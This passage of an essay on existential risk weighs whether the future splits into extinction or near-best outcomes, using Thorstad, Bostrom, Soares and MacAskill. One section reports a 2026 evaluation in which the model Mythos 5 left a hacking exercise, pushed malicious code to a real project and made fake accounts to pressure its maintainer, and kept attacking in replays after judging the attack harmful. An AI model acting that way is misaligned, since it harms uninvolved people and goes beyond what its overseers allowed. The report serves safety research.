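Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out how much hangs on the assumption that danger will fall and stay low. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

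*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999, which is still tiny compared with the futures that make the stakes seem high.

Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can expect an enormous future only if they also accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, and some action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth 160 centuries if the period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century. It is worth three centuries if the period lasts twenty centuries instead, and 1.6 if the period lasts two centuries but risk falls only to 1%.

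A near-best future may require even more safety than this. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, the risk has to stay below about one in 14 million per century.

Falling short of that standard can produce middle outcomes. Suppose value is proportional to how much of the billion years humanity gets, and the risk is one in 10 million per century. The future then has a 41% chance of scoring above 90, a 10% chance of scoring below 10 and about a 50% chance of scoring in between. It would almost certainly score below 10 if the risk were a hundred times higher, and above 90 if it were a hundred times lower. Middle outcomes appear only when the risk is within a fairly narrow band, which favours the two-outcome view. Someone with no idea whether the risk will be one in a thousand or one in a trillion should think it unlikely to fall in that band.

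Thorstad doubted that risk would fall far enough. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he found no detailed account of how wisdom could cut risk so much. Others expect rich societies to spend heavily on safety, but he replied that safety is a global public good, which countries tend to leave others to provide. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but most people who worry about extinction think human technology is far more dangerous.

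He left open whether AI could end the danger, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that can manage the risks, so his paper doesn't refute the full-repair premise. The premise matters more if his doubts are right, because a very long future may then depend on something like an aligned superintelligence.

A very safe world can still be mediocre. An aligned AI does what some person or group wants, and even well-meaning people may not want the best future. A government might ask for security, a company for profits, and voters for a more comfortable version of their current lives. If nobody asks for a near-best future, an AI that just follows instructions has no reason to build one.

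A defender of the premise can reply that a superintelligence would also be an excellent adviser. It could show its users what they were missing and help them think through what they value. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would go further and correct its makers' philosophical mistakes. But advice only helps people willing to hear it. A ruler could order the AI to protect an official creed from criticism, and an AI aligned with the ruler would do this extremely well. Whether people with good advice would end up wanting the same things is a question for moral philosophy as much as for engineering.

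Full repair is also in tension with fragile value. If an AI's slightly wrong goals would make the future nearly worthless, a person's slightly different goals should do so too. Suppose two neighbours' values, after long reflection, differ about as much as a fairly well-trained AI's values differ from either of theirs. If differences of that size are disastrous, a superintelligence aligned with one neighbour is a disaster by the other's standards, but if they are tolerable, so are some misaligned AIs.

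Someone who accepts both premises must believe that human values are similar in the ways that matter and that a misaligned AI's values would be very different from them. This could be true, since people share a biology and much of their history. But AIs learn from human writing, so this view needs an argument.

### Partial alignment in present models

Today's AI systems seem partly aligned. They usually do what people want but occasionally do something alarming, so they may look like a good test of what partial alignment leads to.

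In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

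In October the institute published a study of why this happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue the task and separately asked it whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

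With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every run. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm.

A model can evidently know what people value without acting on it, which weakens Grace's comparison with faces. A model that correctly answers a question about harm has, in a sense, drawn the face with its nose. But its effect on the future depends on the goal that guides its actions, and we may learn little about that goal from good answers. Mythos 5 also found a route to its target that nobody had asked for, which Grace's weak pseudo-agents don't do. The six models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which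 suggests that rival systems can share a fault.

Other results are more encouraging. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models and found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging research. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models. The newer model Opus 5.5 didn't attack in the replays, though Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be partly because it suspected a test more often.

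These results are weak evidence about superintelligence, partly because the replays covered only one kind of task. Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated, so some of its conduct may reflect bad reasoning as well as bad goals. A more capable system might reason better and act on its stated judgement, or it might become more consistent by abandoning that judgement.

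The larger problem is that both sides of the argument about fragile value expect weak systems to be useful and mostly well behaved. In the worked example, the AI with the missing value raises the score from 20 to 60 before it ruins everything. An AI with almost perfect values would also raise the score at first, so observers couldn't tell the two apart at that stage.

### Where the gap comes from

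The gap between the outcomes comes from fragile value and full repair. Fragile value means that near misses score at the bottom of the scale. Without it, a somewhat misaligned AI could produce a future that scores 60. Successes score at the top because of full repair. Otherwise, an aligned AI could produce a safe world that scores 30, even though its users are content with it.

Decisive power mainly raises the stakes. A single system in control of everything could aim for a future that scores 50 as easily as one that scores 0 or 100. Decisive power supports the two-outcome view only by preventing the averaging that would occur if many systems with independent faults shared control.

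Whether a misaligned AI leaves people anything matters enormously to them. But if value grows in proportion to resources, sparing them barely changes the total value of the outcome, so the premise that the AI leaves nothing also only raises the stakes. That premise helps create the gap between the extremes only if a small surviving civilisation would be worth a substantial fraction of the best feasible future.

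## How the choice of yardstick creates or removes the middle

People can leave a middling future out of the debate without showing that it is unlikely. They can call it a catastrophe, or compare it with something so vast that its score rounds to zero.

### Catastrophes with survivors

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he used four new classes that roughly match the old ones. The new classes depend on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever have. In the older list, "posthuman" describes a civilisation whose members far exceed present human abilities.

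| 2002 type | What happens | Nearest 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and permanently flawed way |
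| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value, or keeps only a minuscule part of what it could have had | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

Only the top row requires everyone to die. One of Bostrom's crunches is a world government that ends technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. He gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example, and most people in that novel are healthy and contented, though only because the state has conditioned and drugged them. In one of the shrieks, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The world then reflects the group's peculiar values forever, but Bostrom didn't say that everybody else would be miserable.

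He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but that shrieks had "substantial probability". He also thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. That total includes outcomes in which many people are still alive, so it is wrong to quote the figure as a 25% chance of extinction.

Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, many people want to live long enough to enjoy whatever good things are coming. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, a smooth transition to an excellent posthuman world that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first (unless medicine or preservation after death could save them). Bostrom left open whether to judge the future this way. To someone who judges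 it by its total size, the delay hardly matters, because a civilisation that could last a billion years loses 0.000008% of its time by starting eighty years late.

### Where a loss becomes drastic

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe has no number in it, so people can reasonably disagree about how much loss is drastic.

The even forecast spreads probability uniformly from 0 to 100. If only futures below 10 count as catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. It rises to 50% if the cutoff is 50, and to 90% if the cutoff is 90. The cutoff of 90 removes the middle category, because every future is then either a catastrophe or near-best. But 80% of the probability still lies between 10 and 90, so the forecast is no more concentrated at the extremes than before.

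Greaves surveyed possible definitions of existential catastrophe and asked whether it should mean a loss of potential or of expected value. Potential is what humanity could still achieve, while expected value is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

An event can destroy most of humanity's potential while only slightly reducing the expected value of its future. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of a future that scores 1 and a 10% chance of one that scores 100, for an expected value of 10.9. Governments then sign a treaty that locks in a future scoring 10. Humanity has lost 90% of its potential, since 100 is now out of reach, but expected value has fallen by only about 8%. The treaty is an existential catastrophe if the definition is based on lost potential, but a modest setback if it is based on lost expected value. If a future scoring 100 had been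 certain without the treaty, both losses would have been 90%.

Therefore, if someone defines catastrophe by expected value, the more pessimistic they are about where humanity was heading, the fewer mediocre lock-ins they will count as catastrophes. This makes sense for decisions, though it seems odd at first, because a person who expected a score of about 11 loses little by getting a guaranteed 10.

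### Seven grades instead of two

In 2022 Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted futures into seven grades. They assumed that humanity could in principle reach a large part of the universe, and they judged each future by what happens to that whole region.

| Grade | Standard |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | At least 5% of the value is lost, but the outcome is at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations |
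| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a typical fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

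Soares then considered four scenarios. In the first, people solve every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never develop advanced AI or greatly enhance their own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence takes over the region. In the fourth, a misaligned human-built AI takes it over.

Soares gave odds for the scenario without superintelligence, and called the figures rough and unstable. He thought there was about an 80% chance that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower a humanity that had no superintelligence to defend it. He therefore gave one set of odds that allows for this and another that assumes it doesn't happen. As percentages, they come to:

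| Grade | No superintelligence, aliens possible | No superintelligence, humans left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | about 0% | about 0% |

Soares expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, yet both columns have a lot of probability between the extremes. He described himself as less cynical than the people around him and thought humans would probably do fine if nobody else killed them.

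He also guessed that most alien civilisations would make something "pretty good" or "meh" of their region, rather than something amazing or terrible. He thought evolved species would be more likely than AI systems to share some human values, because evolution had shaped humans too.

By contrast, he expected a misaligned AI to fill the region by default with something like tiny molecular squiggles, with nobody there to experience anything, which counts as Unconscious Meh. He expected this partly because he doubted that such an AI would be conscious. He was about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of a large, varied collection of superintelligent AIs would be. If consciousness turned out to be common among AIs, he could imagine more scenarios in which a misaligned one produced something good.

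Soares's forecast for superintelligence is close to the two-outcome view, but not because of his grading system. The system leaves plenty of room for intermediate futures, and he gave intermediate grades whenever he thought the facts called for them. His confidence about misaligned AI rests on claims about how training shapes goals and which systems are conscious.

Soares's default guess was that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using a fully aligned one. If a gap of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) remains even when no aliens interfere, many of the futures in the 68% score 1 or less out of 100. A forecaster using the 100-point scale could therefore place a Weak Utopia, with glorious human civilisations across millions of galaxies, close to extinction.

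### Three futures, two yardsticks

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "common-sense utopia" for a future that most people would be delighted to get. In it, a hundred billion people live near Earth, happy and free.

A second possibility is that an AI leaves humans one star system and takes everything else. Participants in online debates about AI call this a pension. One of them, in a discussion titled *Arguably the most important topic about which a prediction market has yet been run*, traced the idea to *Creating Friendly AI* by Yudkowsky. The AI "pensions us off" with a percentage of the galaxy, in return for having been its parents, and keeps the rest. (The participant accepted that there are reasons not to expect a pension.)

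The third is MacAskill and Assadi's case of a misaligned superintelligence that keeps some humans around as humans keep giant pandas.

Scoring these by the share of resources well used requires a guess about how much there is to use. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach, each with a hundred billion stars, and each star can support a hundred billion good lives at a time. The best feasible future then has 10^31 people alive at once. Suppose too that value is proportional to the number of people alive.

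| Future | Score out of 100 by share of resources well used | How life goes for the people in it |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 10^−18 | Excellent |
| One star system, while an AI takes the rest | 10^−18 if the AI makes nothing of value | Excellent, if the AI leaves people alone |
| Protected species | 10^−18 or less | Perhaps long and comfortable, but with no say over what happens |

On the cosmic yardstick, all three are almost exactly as bad as extinction, because a score of 10^−18 is a billionth of a billionth of a point.

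Judged by how the lives go, the futures are far apart. The common-sense utopia is about as good as most people can imagine. It would easily meet Yudkowsky's rough 2001 summary of Friendliness, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Daily life in the pensioned star system could be just as good, though some of its people might resent having lost everything beyond it. The protected humans' lives are harder to score, because someone who cares only about comfort could rate them highly, while someone who thinks a good life must include running one's own affairs might rate them barely better than captivity. Their future is the most likely to land in the middle on this second yardstick.

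Even more strangely, a common-sense utopia around one star, with the rest of the region empty, belongs in Conscious Meh under Soares and Bensinger's grades. It is worse than filling a billion galaxies with fairly happy people, at least if numbers matter, but it is better than nothing, and its hundred billion people have a lot of conscious experience.

The participant in the discussion with Moorhouse warned that scores this low needn't mean bleak lives. A score near zero compares a future with what else could have happened, and someone living in that future would have no way to feel the comparison.

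The comparison also depends on which other futures were possible. If a hundred billion people at a time lived near Earth for a billion years, and each life lasted a hundred years, there would be 10^18 lives, a hundred times as many as in Bostrom's calculation. If people can never settle other stars, a common-sense utopia could be close to the best feasible future and score near 100. Its score would be lower if they could settle other stars, even if its inhabitants lived exactly the same lives.

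Two of the futures in the table also differ in a way that neither yardstick captures, since the same number of people live equally good lives in both. If the people in the common-sense utopia have chosen to stay near home, and their descendants could choose otherwise, humanity still has its potential but isn't using it, so this isn't an existential catastrophe. If an AI has taken every other star, the potential is gone, which probably is an existential catastrophe.

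A small human share also doesn't always mean a low total. The total depends more on what the AI does with the other stars than on who owns them. If it fills them with flourishing minds of its own kind, the pension future could score near 100 under a moral view that counts those minds as valuable. Soares thought humanity might be better off sharing the universe with friendly aliens than having all of it, because much of the value could come from meeting them. He even found it plausible that people would be glad to have traded with a race of crystals that felt nothing.

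### How good is okay?

A 2023 dispute about where to draw the line concerned a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. Users could bet on why artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would turn out well if it did. The market, titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, defined "okay" strictly. The future had to reach at least 20% of the maximum "cosmopolitan value" it could have attained, and people alive at the time had to escape death and any other awful fate. Cosmopolitan value covers minds of all kinds, including very strange ones. The maximum was what would result from correctly working out and following what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

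The two conditions belong to different yardsticks. A future that scored 95 would fail if the AI killed everyone now alive in reaching it. A future in which everyone now alive lived happily for a million years, but on only 1% of the available resources, would also fail.

The participant who brought up the pension asked why 20% was okay and 0.00002% was not. If a billion galaxies are within reach, 0.00002% of them is two hundred, and the participant expected that having that many would feel great.

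Someone replied that people can't feel the difference today because both amounts seem infinite to them, but that they would feel it later, when they learned they could have had a million times more. This person asked readers to imagine finding out that their own lives could have been a million times better, but somebody else had decided the lesser version was good enough.

A third participant replied by analogy that someone playing Russian roulette with a lottery ticket in one hand should call it an okay result to survive without winning the lottery. The participant also thought it would be "fairly disingenuous" to warn that AI will probably turn out badly for humans while counting hundreds of galaxies full of humans as a bad outcome.

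This last complaint seems right as a point about communication. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to extinction and a 40% chance to a generous pension. Under the market's definition, the forecaster could accurately announce an 80% chance that things won't be okay, but nearly everyone who heard this would think it meant an 80% chance of death or misery. However, no one in the exchange showed that the forecasters who expect doom get their numbers by counting pensions as doom, and Soares, for one, expects everyone to die.

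In the same discussion, the defender of the 20% line called it "arbitrary and personal" and said it marked roughly the point at which they would stop looking for something better and take what was on offer. This makes it a reasonable way to decide when to settle, but it has no special moral significance, because a future scoring 19 is hardly any worse than one scoring 21.

Economists often model the benefit of wealth as logarithmic, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same benefit. Another participant thought this model breaks down near zero, where it makes the loss infinite, but still felt that the gap between extinction and a millionth of the reachable universe was bigger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth.

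A scale that counts orders of magnitude creates a middle between extinction and the best case. Suppose the best case has 10^31 people alive at a time. Extinction scores 0, and any other future scores 100 × log₁₀(*N*) / 31, where *N* is the number of people alive at a time.

| Future | People at a time | Proportional score | Order-of-magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 10^11 | 10^−18 | 35 |
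| One full galaxy | 10^22 | 10^−7 | 71 |
| 0.00002% of everything | 2 × 10^24 | 0.00002 | 78 |
| 20% of everything | 2 × 10^30 | 20 | 98 |
| Everything | 10^31 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns show the same futures scored in two ways. With proportional scores, the common-sense utopia is almost worthless and the market's minimum for "okay" is a middle outcome. Scoring by order of magnitude raises the common-sense utopia to a middle outcome and the market's minimum to near-best.

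(The second scale is only an illustration. It ignores how well anyone's life goes, so today's eight billion people would score 32, hardly less than the common-sense utopia.)

The scale defines value by the risks one would think worth taking, so these scores also imply choices between gambles. Someone who scores one full galaxy at 71 must prefer a guarantee of that galaxy to a 70% chance of everything and a 30% chance of extinction. On the proportional scale, it would be better to trade that guarantee for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of everything, with extinction otherwise. Most people would be horrified by that trade, which is some evidence that they don't value the future proportionally.

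### The case for the cosmic yardstick

There is a reasonable case for the cosmic yardstick. Anyone who thinks a second happy planet adds as much value as the first should apply the same reasoning to the third, and it isn't obvious where to stop. If value grows in proportion to scale, a civilisation that stays around one star when it could have filled a billion galaxies has lost nearly all the value it could have had, even though its people can't feel the loss. Many people who worry about extinction do so partly because of the future generations who would never live. Those generations wouldn't exist to complain about it, and the same is true of the people who would have lived in other galaxies.

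A defender can also say that intuitions about these numbers are unreliable. Nobody can picture two hundred galaxies of people, let alone a billion. If both feel like "a great many", the feeling that they are about equally good is weak evidence that they are.

One participant in the discussion of the prediction market thought the answer depends on whose perspective one takes. For people alive now, 0.00002% would feel wonderful. But if the question is how much welfare the universe contains, and welfare rises roughly in proportion to the number of galaxies, then 0.00002% is far worse than 20%. The participant would personally have been happy with the smaller share. That position seems coherent, since a person can be happy with their own outcome and still consider it a disaster for total welfare.

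An online post called *p utopia is more important than p doom* uses the cosmic yardstick to compare a utopia with a future in which a superintelligence serves "normal human values". The author calculated that the second "hardly contributes" to the expected value of the future. Someone objected that a superintelligence aligned to normal human values sounded like a big win. The author pointed to the mathematics in reply, but allowed that there may be reasons to compromise with people who have other values.

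Using the numbers above, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia contributes about 10^−18 points of expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future contributes 10^−7 points, about a hundred billion times as much. On this yardstick, it would be a huge mistake to give up the one-in-a-billion chance to secure the 90% chance.

The objector could treat this as a reason to reject proportional value, and the author could treat it as a reason to aim higher than normal human values. Both can accept every figure, so the arithmetic can't settle which of them is right. But it does show that someone who relies on the cosmic yardstick to dismiss the middle can't also offer a comfortable human future as the good outcome, because that future is a failure by the same yardstick.

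Proportional scores can also empty the middle without producing the cluster near 100 that the two-outcome view needs. Suppose someone has no idea how far civilisation will spread, and so treats every order of magnitude from one person to 10^31 people as equally likely. Then 97% of the probability falls below a score of 10, 3% between 10 and 90, and about 0.15% above 90. To expect a cluster near 100, one needs some reason to think that a civilisation that avoids disaster will go on to use almost everything it can reach, and use it well.

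## Whether futures that avoid catastrophe end up near the best

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons to expect few middling futures. Societies that are good enough might keep improving until they are nearly ideal. Value might have a ceiling so low that most surviving civilisations come close to it. Or one use of resources might be so much better than the others that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi think none of these reasons strongly supports Dichotomy, though the matter isn't obvious to them.

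### Convergence

The first argument expands on the remark in Bostrom's 2013 email that good enough civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", that is, get ever closer to the best path. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape, so that none stay suspended halfway.

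Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He thought the size of the future alone couldn't justify putting existential risk first unless we were highly confident of convergence.

In this remark, Bostrom doesn't say what would lead civilisations towards the best path. People might discover what is right and act on it, or cultural evolution might force all societies to become alike. Cultural evolution could easily make them all mediocre. MacAskill and Assadi accept that Dichotomy would still hold, since futures would cluster at extinction and at this one kind of society. If fewer than one future in 10,000 did better, the mediocre society would even count as the best feasible future and score 100, though few people would call it a utopia.

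The immortal dictator is a problem for both mechanisms. The dictator has no rivals, so cultural evolution has nothing to select between. The dictator might also learn what is good and not care. If learning it would automatically change the dictator's goals, the dictator has a reason to avoid learning it, just as someone who loves steak may avoid documentaries about slaughterhouses.

Still, a surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) thought that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a "mostly-great" future, meaning one that scores at least 50. The best argument on their side is about what people do with extreme wealth. Suppose someone's preferences take the form

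*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goods. Each extra dollar of selfish spending adds less than the one before, so *f* flattens out. But a second rescued child matters as much as the first, so *g* is a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

For example, let *f*(*x*) be 10 × ln(*x*) and *g*(*y*) be *y*, with both amounts in millions of dollars. This person spends the first $10 million on themselves, because up to that point they value another dollar spent on themselves more than one spent on moral goods. They spend the rest on moral goods.

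| Wealth | Spent on self | Share spent on moral goods |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | 0% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 99.9% |

If the person cared a thousand times less about moral goods, the switch would come at $10 billion, and someone with $10 trillion would still give away 99.9%. Superintelligence could make the people who run society millions or billions of times richer than anyone in charge today. So even people who care only faintly about the good might end up devoting nearly all their resources to it. The only exceptions would be people with essentially no such concern.

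One problem is that some selfish wants don't level off. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Wanting to be the richest person alive levels off for whoever achieves it, but if many people want it, their combined demand has no limit.

The larger problem is that *g* represents whatever the person believes to be good. A deeply religious person with a billion galaxies might fill them with temples. The argument shows that most of the universe's resources will go toward satisfying wants that never level off, but not that those wants will be good.

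Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because billionaires may plan to give later, and a billion dollars is very little compared with a galaxy.

A defender of convergence could distinguish two kinds of moral motivation. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to share arguments and evidence, and their opinions should move closer as they do. People attached to a particular cause don't have the same reason. If one person wants to help cows and another wants to help chickens, more information about the world might not settle their disagreement.

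### A ceiling on value

The second argument is that a near-best future is easy to reach because value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi consider theories of the form

*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

Here *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the wellbeing of each individual, and *f* is a function that always rises but never passes some maximum. One example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out.

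For example, if every life counts as equally good, a future could score 100 × tanh(*N* / *K*), where *N* is the number of lives ever lived and *K* sets how soon the curve flattens. About 10^11 people have lived so far. A common-sense utopia near Earth that lasted a billion years would add 10^18 lives, and a galaxy full of people would add 10^29 over the same period.

| *K* | All lives so far | Common-sense utopia | One full galaxy |
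|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10^17 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |
| 10^25 | 10^−12 | 0.00001 | 100 |

The two-outcome view holds only if something like the middle row is right. In the top row, humanity has already reached the ceiling, so a long future would add almost nothing. In the bottom row, a happy solar system is nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi say the ceiling has to fall within a relatively small range. But in this example, *K* can be anywhere from about 10^12 to 7 × 10^17, which seems wide enough for the ceiling to fall within it without much luck.

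A ceiling also fits many people's intuitions and avoids some paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so anyone who maximises expected winnings should give up everything they own to play. A ceiling on the value of the prize avoids this conclusion.

But a ceiling on the value of the whole universe has odd consequences. How much good we can do today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and on whether distant aliens are happy. If there are a great many aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that value might then be roughly proportional to resources in practice, which removes the effect of the ceiling. (This works for curves that flatten slowly, such as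 *N* / (*N* + *K*). It can fail for their own example, tanh, which flattens so fast that a first happy star could be worth far more than a second however many aliens there are.)

A defender can avoid the problem by capping the value of the difference humanity makes, as in the table. It is harder to say what happens when that value falls below zero.

Suppose the future will fill the solar system with beings who suffer intensely throughout very long lives. Someone could switch on a machine that might end this civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts, but might instead make the future ten times as big and just as terrible. If there were a limit to how bad a future could be, the original future might score −99 and the larger one −100. Any chance of the painless ending above 1% would then justify switching the machine on, which seems badly wrong. If ten times as much suffering is ten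 times as bad, the chance has to be above 90%, which MacAskill and Assadi find at least fairly plausible. However bad a future is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

So the natural version of this theory limits how good a future can be but not how bad, and it no longer supports Dichotomy. A bad future could have any value below zero, and making one somewhat less bad could be among the best things anyone can do.

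It may also imply that survival is bad on average. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is already near the ceiling, a universe full of suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. It would then outweigh all the good futures if its probability were above one in 10^22. One reply is that beings with any control over their lives wouldn't put up with such conditions. That may make such a universe very unlikely, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that its probability is below one in 10^22.

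Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes two ways to value a future that contains both good and bad. One can apply the curve to the goods and the bads separately and add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve once. The choice matters for a civilisation across 10^22 stars that is wonderful except for one star system full of suffering. If *K* is 10^17 and suffering counts as much as happiness, the separate method gives 100 for the goods and −100 for the bads, for a total of 0, so the suffering in one system cancels the good in all the others.

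The combined method gives this civilisation 100, which seems more sensible. But it gives 0 to a future in which a million galaxies of happiness are exactly balanced by a million galaxies of suffering, and 100 to the same future with one more happy star system. It is strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely unless people deliberately aim for what is best, and "easygoing" if it doesn't. Of the kinds of view they consider, they find only one that is easygoing. It puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and it subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve that levels off at that ceiling. They think this view is rather implausible, but its rivals have strange implications too, so someone might still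 reasonably hold it.

### A best use far better than the rest

The third argument is based on "valorium", MacAskill and Assadi's term for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. Perhaps valorium is so good that a civilisation that makes anything else achieves almost nothing by comparison. This argument assumes neither convergence nor a ceiling.

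To make this precise, they consider how efficiently future people are likely to turn resources into value. They compare the top uses of resources, which are at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile, with ordinary good uses, which do some good but fall below that threshold. Extremity of the Best is their name for the claim that ordinary good uses are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as the top ones.

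This doesn't follow from the fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, because the outcome depends on what people are likely to make. MacAskill and Assadi point out that nearly every arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

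These reports suggest that the best experiences are far better than the average one, but a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either writer would have made the trade.

On the other side, some research suggests that pleasure rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, as perceived brightness, loudness and weight do under the Weber–Fechner law. If so, adding more resources to an experience soon adds little pleasure. But the law might hold only within each kind of experience, not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

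MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years in which every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is implicitly denying that the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi think the first option is either better or at least not clearly worse.

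However, people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution would tend to make pain more extreme than joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time. A mind designed differently might feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

All this assumes that value consists of good experiences. If the appreciation of beauty is valuable in itself, it is hard to know how to check whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism. Moorhouse and MacAskill were more confident in 2025, when they wrote that the very best uses of resources probably achieve far more than almost any others. But their argument didn't require a thousandfold difference between the best uses and ordinary ones, since a future can fall short of 50 with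 a smaller difference.

### Dividing the universe

Even if valorium exists, a civilisation could make some valorium and some of everything else. Different groups might settle different regions of space, in rough proportion to their power at the time. If everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per unit of resources as the groups that make valorium, the future's score roughly equals the percentage of resources those groups hold, so a 37% share gives a score of about 37. One person could also split their budget between selfish projects, worthwhile projects and well-meant mistakes.

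MacAskill and Assadi use this as a general argument against Dichotomy. It also weakens the case from convergence, because some groups may settle into societies that never improve. It weakens the case from a ceiling on value less, since a small share of resources could be enough to reach the ceiling, but only if the other groups don't use their shares to make things that are actively bad.

People can also influence the shares. If a slightly larger part of the population holds good moral views when settlement begins, the future could be slightly better forever, a kind of change that Dichotomy rules out.

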